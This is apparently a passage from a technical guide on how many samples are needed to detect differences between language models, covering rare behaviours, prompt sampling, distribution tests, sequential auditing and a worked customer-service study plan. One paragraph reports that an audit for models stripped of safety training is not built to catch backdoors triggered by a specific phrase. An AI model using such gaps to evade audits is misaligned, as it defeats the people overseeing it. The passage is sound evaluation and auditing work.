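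API-TAIL is designed to ignore some real differences. It treats a change of temperature as harmless, although users would receive different text. Its list of legitimate configurations also includes versions with 4-bit weights, which Gao and colleagues built their audit to detect. An auditor must therefore decide, before choosing a test, whether a compressed copy of a model counts as the same model.

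## How many samples does it take to detect a difference?

The number of responses needed to detect a difference depends most on the size of the difference. Detecting one half as large takes about four times as many responses. Rare behaviours, varied prompts and repeated testing also increase the number. Comparing raw texts without features, kernels or clusters would take more responses than anyone could collect.

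### One yes-or-no feature

Suppose an evaluator counts the responses that have one feature, such as refusing to answer. Model A has it at rate a and model B at rate b, and the evaluator collects n independent responses from each. The difference between the two observed rates then has a standard error of

√((a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true one, and 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors short of it. For 80% power, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

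n = 7.85 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (a − b)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, before rounding.

| Rate in A | Rate in B | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Detecting a gap of 2 percentage points takes fewer responses when the rates are near 10% than when they are near 50%, because measured rates vary more from sample to sample near 50%. But when both rates are low, the gap between them is also small, so telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about ten times as many responses as telling 1% from 2%.

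The formula is an approximation that underestimates the number of samples needed when the counts are very small. In the earlier example, A produced "I don't know" 20% of the time and B never did. The formula gives 32 responses per model, but the exact test used there has a power of only 64% at that sample size.

### Rare behaviours

Seeing a behaviour once takes fewer responses than comparing its rate in two models. If it occurs in one response in 1,000, the chance of missing it in n responses is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000. So an evaluator who finds none in 3,000 responses can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about eight times as many responses, because the evaluator needs dozens of instances to compare.

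Sampling n outputs reveals almost nothing about rates far below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the observed rate is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people use these models so much that behaviour too rare to show up in testing will occur after release. For example, a one-in-a-million behaviour has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 test responses, but would appear about ten times a day in a service that gives 10 million responses daily.

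An average rate also doesn't show how misbehaviour is spread across prompts. Suppose A misbehaves in one response in 10,000 on every prompt, while B misbehaves 10% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. The average rates are equal, but anyone who finds one of B's bad prompts can trigger the behaviour in about ten tries on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore samples many responses to each prompt and records the share that show the behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the prompts with the largest shares. The 99th percentile of these shares is roughly the largest share to expect among 100 prompts, and the 99.99th is roughly the largest to expect among 10,000.

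### More prompts or more samples per prompt?

The two-proportion formula assumes independent responses, but ten responses to one prompt provide less information about other prompts than one response to each of ten. To see how much less, let d be the true difference between the two models' average scores on a prompt. With r responses from each model, the evaluator observes d plus some sampling luck. The luck averages to zero on every prompt, so it is uncorrelated with d and the two variances add. Let ω² be the variance of d across prompts, and let σ_A² and σ_B² be the variances of each model's scores within a prompt, averaged over prompts. Taking the mean of r independent responses divides the within-prompt variances by r, and taking the mean over m independently chosen prompts divides everything by m:

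Var = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/r) / m

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this variance to find the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ with 80% power:

m = 7.85 × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/r) / δ²

In one of Miller's examples, both models' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, with a correlation of 0.5. That makes ω² equal to 1/12 and each within-prompt variance 1/6. With 198 prompts, going from one response per prompt to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, having put ω² at 1/9, which doesn't follow from the stated correlation.)

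If new prompts are freely available, it is always best to spread a fixed number of responses over as many prompts as possible. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 responses per model, with ω² = 0.01 and σ_A² + σ_B² = 0.30. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Prompts (m) | Samples per prompt (r) | Standard error, all possible prompts | Standard error, these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
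| 1,000 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.61 | 1.73 |

The last column applies when the chosen prompts are the whole population of interest, as when a company uses a model only to answer 200 standard questions. There are no other prompts to generalise to, so ω² drops out and the variance is (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(mr). Only the total number of responses matters, provided every prompt gets the same number. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers it wrong to treat the prompts as the whole population for most benchmarks, since people usually care about the ability behind the answers, not those particular questions.

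Good prompts do cost something, especially if someone has to write them and check the answers. Suppose each prompt costs c₁ and each further pair of responses, one from A and one from B, costs c₂. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

r = √((σ_A² + σ_B²) × c₁ / (ω² × c₂))

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalent rule for a single model's score. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for estimating its score on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for those 99 problems alone.

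Sampling each prompt repeatedly helps more when measuring differences between models than when measuring single scores, because comparing models on the same prompts already removes much of the variation in difficulty. Wang measured the remaining variation between prompts and the sampling noise for many pairs of models, and found that the sampling noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair had to differ by about 8 points to reach significance with one response per problem, and by 2 to 4 points after averaging over many responses. Zhou and colleagues also had less sampling noise to average out because they used a low temperature.

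Lowering the temperature changes the output distribution, and it also isn't a good way to reduce the noise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half of them and always wrong on the rest. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which more samples per question can't reduce.

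Related prompts aren't independent either. MGSM has 2,500 mathematics questions, but they are translations of only 250. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error nearly doubled. It tripled for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly keeps all the paraphrases of a question together when it resamples questions to estimate uncertainty.

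### Why the MMD test needs repeated samples

With one response per prompt from each model (r = 1), an evaluator can compare average scores but can't use the MMD test of Gao and colleagues. Their kernel ignores pairs of responses to different prompts, so the test has no pairs from the same model to use. The estimate then contains only the similarity between A's and B's responses. Swapping the labels within a prompt doesn't change that similarity, so every relabeling gives the same estimate and the p-value is 1.

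The test works with two responses per prompt, but each prompt is much more informative with more. With r responses to a prompt, each model provides r(r − 1)/2 same-model pairs, which is 1 pair at r = 2 and 45 at r = 10. An auditor who collects 250 responses from each model gets 125 same-model pairs per model from 125 prompts with two responses each, or 1,125 from 25 prompts with ten each. The median power of 77.4% reported earlier came from the second design, but that design covers fewer prompts and could miss a difference that appears on only a few kinds of request.

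### Whole distributions

A test of one feature can miss a difference in every other feature. Computer scientists have worked out how many samples a test needs if it must detect any difference at all, a problem they call closeness testing. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, consider two unknown distributions over K possible outputs. The test has to distinguish identical distributions from distributions at least ε apart, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or twice the total variation distance. To be right at least two-thirds of the time, it needs a number of samples proportional to the larger of

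K^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and K^(1/2) / ε²

No test can improve on this number by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For large K, it is still far smaller than the K/ε² samples needed to estimate either distribution to the same accuracy. By the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), reducing the chance of error from one in three to one in 100 multiplies the first term by only about 1.6.

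For raw text, however, K is enormous. For responses of 250 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, K^(2/3) has more than 850 digits. Even without gibberish, K is too large. If a response involves just 100 choices between two equally likely words, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible responses, and K^(2/3) is about 10²⁰.

The test statistic used by Chan and colleagues shows what goes wrong. Let X be the number of times a particular response occurs among A's samples, and Y the number of times among B's. The response contributes

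((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

to the total. If it occurs twice in A's samples and never in B's, it contributes 1. If it occurs once in each, it contributes −1. A response that occurs only once overall contributes exactly 0, so a sample of long texts in which nothing repeats gives a total of 0 whether the models are identical or have no output in common. Gao and colleagues tried this statistic, up to a constant factor, and found that it lost power rapidly as responses got longer.

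Features, kernels and clusters avoid the problem by giving up some detail. A yes-or-no feature reduces K to 2. A string kernel counts similar responses as partial matches, so it doesn't need exact repeats. With 500 clusters and a total variation distance of 0.1 between the cluster shares, the formula gives about 560 samples, times an unspecified constant.

### MAUVE's error and the number of clusters

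MAUVE uses clusters, so its accuracy depends on both the number of samples and the number of clusters. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, proved a bound for a close relative of MAUVE, the frontier integral. It averages the divergences of P and Q from their mixture over all mixing weights, instead of taking the area under a curve. With k clusters and n samples from each side, its expected error is at most a constant times

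√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

up to logarithmic factors. The first two terms come from estimating the share of texts in k clusters from only n samples, some of which leave clusters empty. The last comes from treating all the texts in a cluster as the same. More clusters reduce the last term but increase the others.

When n is much larger than k, the k/n term is negligible. The other two terms are equal when √(k/n) = 1/k, which gives k³ = n, or k = n^(1/3). With this k, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples.

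For 5,000 samples, this rule would give 17 clusters, but Pillutla and colleagues used 500. The rule doesn't settle what the default k should be. The bound has unknown constants, so the best k could be many times larger or smaller than n^(1/3). The 1/k term requires a partition chosen with knowledge of P and Q, and nobody has shown that k-means clustering of embeddings achieves it. The √(k/n) term describes the worst case, in which texts are spread evenly over the clusters. If the share of texts in successive clusters falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the term becomes (ln k)/√n. With 500 clusters and 5,000 samples, that is 0.09 instead of 0.32. Pillutla and colleagues cite this to justify using many clusters on real data. The bound is more useful as a warning that having only a handful of samples per cluster can produce a large error.

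### Small samples exaggerate distances

With a small sample, that error is more likely to make the models look farther apart than they are, because each sample misses some of the texts its model can produce, and A's sample and B's sample miss different ones. Liu and colleagues note that clustering has the opposite effect because it hides differences within clusters.

Suppose models A and B are identical and spread their texts evenly over 500 clusters. The true total variation distance is 0, but with 500 samples from each model, the distance between the observed cluster shares would average about 0.52. That average falls to 0.18 with 5,000 samples and to 0.06 with 50,000. An evaluator who drew 5,000 samples from one model and 500 from another could wrongly conclude that the second was much farther from the reference, when the only difference was sample size.

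The baseline comparison of A with itself therefore needs the same sample sizes as the main comparison. Adding a constant to every count reduces the bias, especially when there are few samples per cluster. The MMD estimate leaves out pairs of a response with itself, so it is correct on average at any sample size. When two models are identical, the estimate is often slightly negative.

### Repeated looks at the data

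Sample-size formulas assume that the evaluator tests once, after collecting all the data. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has a false-positive rate of 14%. With ten batches, the rate is 19%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard on which models answered 2,000 questions and the evaluator checked the results repeatedly. Standard methods correct for the number of pairs of models but not for the repeated checks. They gave at least one wrong range of ranks in 30% of runs with one paired test and 51% with another.

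The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance and test once. If two looks are planned, testing at 2.5% each time keeps the overall false positive rate below 5%. Anyone who wants to look after every response can use a sequential test based on betting. The test tracks an imaginary bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. In that case the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

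For example, a test can use only the prompts that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each such prompt is as likely to favour A as B. A bettor who stakes half their wealth on A each time multiplies it by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss, so with equally accurate models the wealth stays the same on average. Eight wins in a row raise it from 1 to 25.6, which is enough to reject. A one-sided test planned for exactly five such prompts would reject after five wins, so being able to stop at any time requires more prompts in this case.

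*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test for changes in a model's behaviour. Software scores each response for a property such as toxicity, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the next one. The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and compared them with the originals. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and more altered versions took fewer prompts. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5%. The researchers caution that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates.

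The same approach can produce a confidence sequence, an interval that the evaluator updates after every response. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) constructed such sequences for one model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They used results from older models to choose the most informative next question, but picking questions at random sometimes worked better.

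How many extra samples these methods need, or how much power they lose, depends on the design. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a threshold valid at every sample size multiplied the number of questions needed by 2.15 on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000. In one experiment in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), a betting-style test had a power of 0.44, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary test. The paper's method, which stops when it can predict the ordinary test's result, reached 0.91 with a slightly larger maximum sample. Stopping early often reduced the average number of samples by about 25%.

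Another option is to stop sampling once the confidence interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimate is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes this approach, and stopping early changed its estimates by at most 0.015 on average. Sequential methods add little to a one-off comparison with a fixed budget. They are more useful for monitoring a service, where testing has no natural end.

### Many features at once

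When an evaluator tests many features, the Bonferroni correction described earlier is stricter than necessary. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many differences. It compares the smallest of h p-values with 0.05/h, the next with 0.05/(h − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it reports. It finds the largest i for which the ith smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/h, and reports the differences with the i smallest p-values.

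Suppose five features have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400. Bonferroni finds one difference, Holm finds two and Benjamini–Hochberg finds four. Holm suits a report in which any false claim would be a serious problem, and Benjamini–Hochberg a search for differences to check later. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers both, and applies them to every pairwise comparison of models so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

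When an evaluator corrects for testing many features, the required sample size grows much more slowly than the number of features. For 20 features, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, and keeping 80% power takes 1.9 times as many responses. The evaluator can also explore any number of features on one half of the prompts and test only the few most promising on the other half.

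### Detectable but trivial

With enough responses, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If A refuses 10.0% of requests and B refuses 10.2%, a million responses from each would typically give a p-value of about three in a million, though few users would notice the difference. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested whether models could draw random numbers from a named distribution. Because they had 1,000 samples per test, they lowered the significance threshold to 0.01 to avoid making too much of minor deviations. The lower threshold offers little protection, because detecting the same deviation with 80% power takes only about 50% more samples. As the researchers point out, sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows, but a true mismatch remains.

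A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter (the margin) and report a confidence interval for the difference. If the margin is 2 points and the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5, the difference is real but trivial. If the interval runs from −1 to 5, the study was too small to show whether the difference matters. An interval entirely inside the margin, between −2 and 2, is evidence that the models are equivalent on that feature. For two models that both refuse 10% of the time, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 3,900 responses each, about as many as it takes to distinguish 10% from 12%.

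Sequential tests can also include a margin. The test in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) subtracts the margin from each new estimate of the difference, so the bettor's wealth tends to grow only if the true difference exceeds the margin. Richter and colleagues let users set a tolerance, and in one audit they set it to the distance between two copies of Llama 3 with different sampling settings. The test then ignored differences no larger than such a change in settings would cause, but still detected five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

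Allowing a margin of difference when comparing whole distributions requires many more samples. Chan and colleagues note that distinguishing a small distance from a large one takes a number of samples proportional to K/log K, compared with K^(2/3) for distinguishing identical distributions from distant ones. It is therefore much easier to show that two models are equivalent on a few chosen features than in everything they write.

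### A worked study plan

Suppose a company wants to replace model A with a cheaper model, B, in a customer-service tool. The tool uses a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, so the study uses the same settings. The company cares most about the share of correct answers, but it will also test for differences in refusals, invented policies, overlong replies and replies in the wrong language, for a total of five tests.

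In a pilot, the company draws 100 prompts at random from past requests and collects three responses to each from both models. At least two per prompt are needed to separate sampling luck from real variation between prompts, and Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three. For each model, the company calculates the variance of the three scores on each prompt, dividing by 2 rather than 3, and averages these variances over the prompts. This gives 0.11 for A and 0.13 for B. The observed differences between the models have a variance of 0.10 across prompts. Sampling luck accounts for (0.11 + 0.13)/3 = 0.08 of this, so ω² is about 0.02.

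The company also collects a second set of three responses per prompt from A and compares it with the first. A significant difference between the two sets would suggest a fault in the set-up, such as stored answers or a service that changed during the study.

The **smallest difference of interest** is 3 points of accuracy, because a loss that large would lead to complaints that cost the company more than B saves. The company sets this margin before the main study and doesn't adjust it to match the difference seen in the pilot, which is too noisy to plan around.

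To allow for five tests, the company plans for a significance threshold of 0.01, which raises the factor in the formula from 7.85 to 11.68. Checking the correct answer to a new prompt costs $1, and generating and grading a pair of responses costs $0.25. The rule for r gives √(0.24 × 1 / (0.02 × 0.25)), or about 7 pairs of responses per prompt.

| Samples per prompt (r) | Prompts (m) | Responses per model | Cost |
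|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,374 | 3,374 | $4,218 |
| 4 | 1,039 | 4,156 | $2,078 |
| 7 | 705 | 4,935 | $1,939 |
| 10 | 571 | 5,710 | $1,999 |
| 20 | 416 | 8,320 | $2,496 |

The cost hardly changes between four and ten samples per prompt, so the exact choice matters little. The estimate of ω² is a bigger concern, because it comes from only 100 prompts. If the true value were 0.03, seven samples per prompt would require 835 prompts, and the company might reasonably budget for that. If the tool answered only 200 fixed questions, ω² would drop out of the calculation, and 16 responses per question from each model would be enough.

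These numbers are for accuracy. If invented policies occur in one response in 1,000, the same study would probably reveal that they happen but couldn't show that B doubles the rate.

The company analyses the data once, using prompts that weren't in the pilot, and applies Holm's method to the five p-values to correct for multiple comparisons. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts with all their responses. If managers insist on seeing results as they arrive, the company has to switch to a sequential test before the first look and budget for more responses.

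Suppose B's measured accuracy is 2.6 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.3 points and a p-value of 0.003. B is very probably worse, but the study doesn't settle whether the loss exceeds 3 points. The report should give that interval, not just the p-value, along with the results for all five features. It should also state the model versions, every decoding setting, m and r, how the company chose the prompts, and how many times anyone looked at the data.
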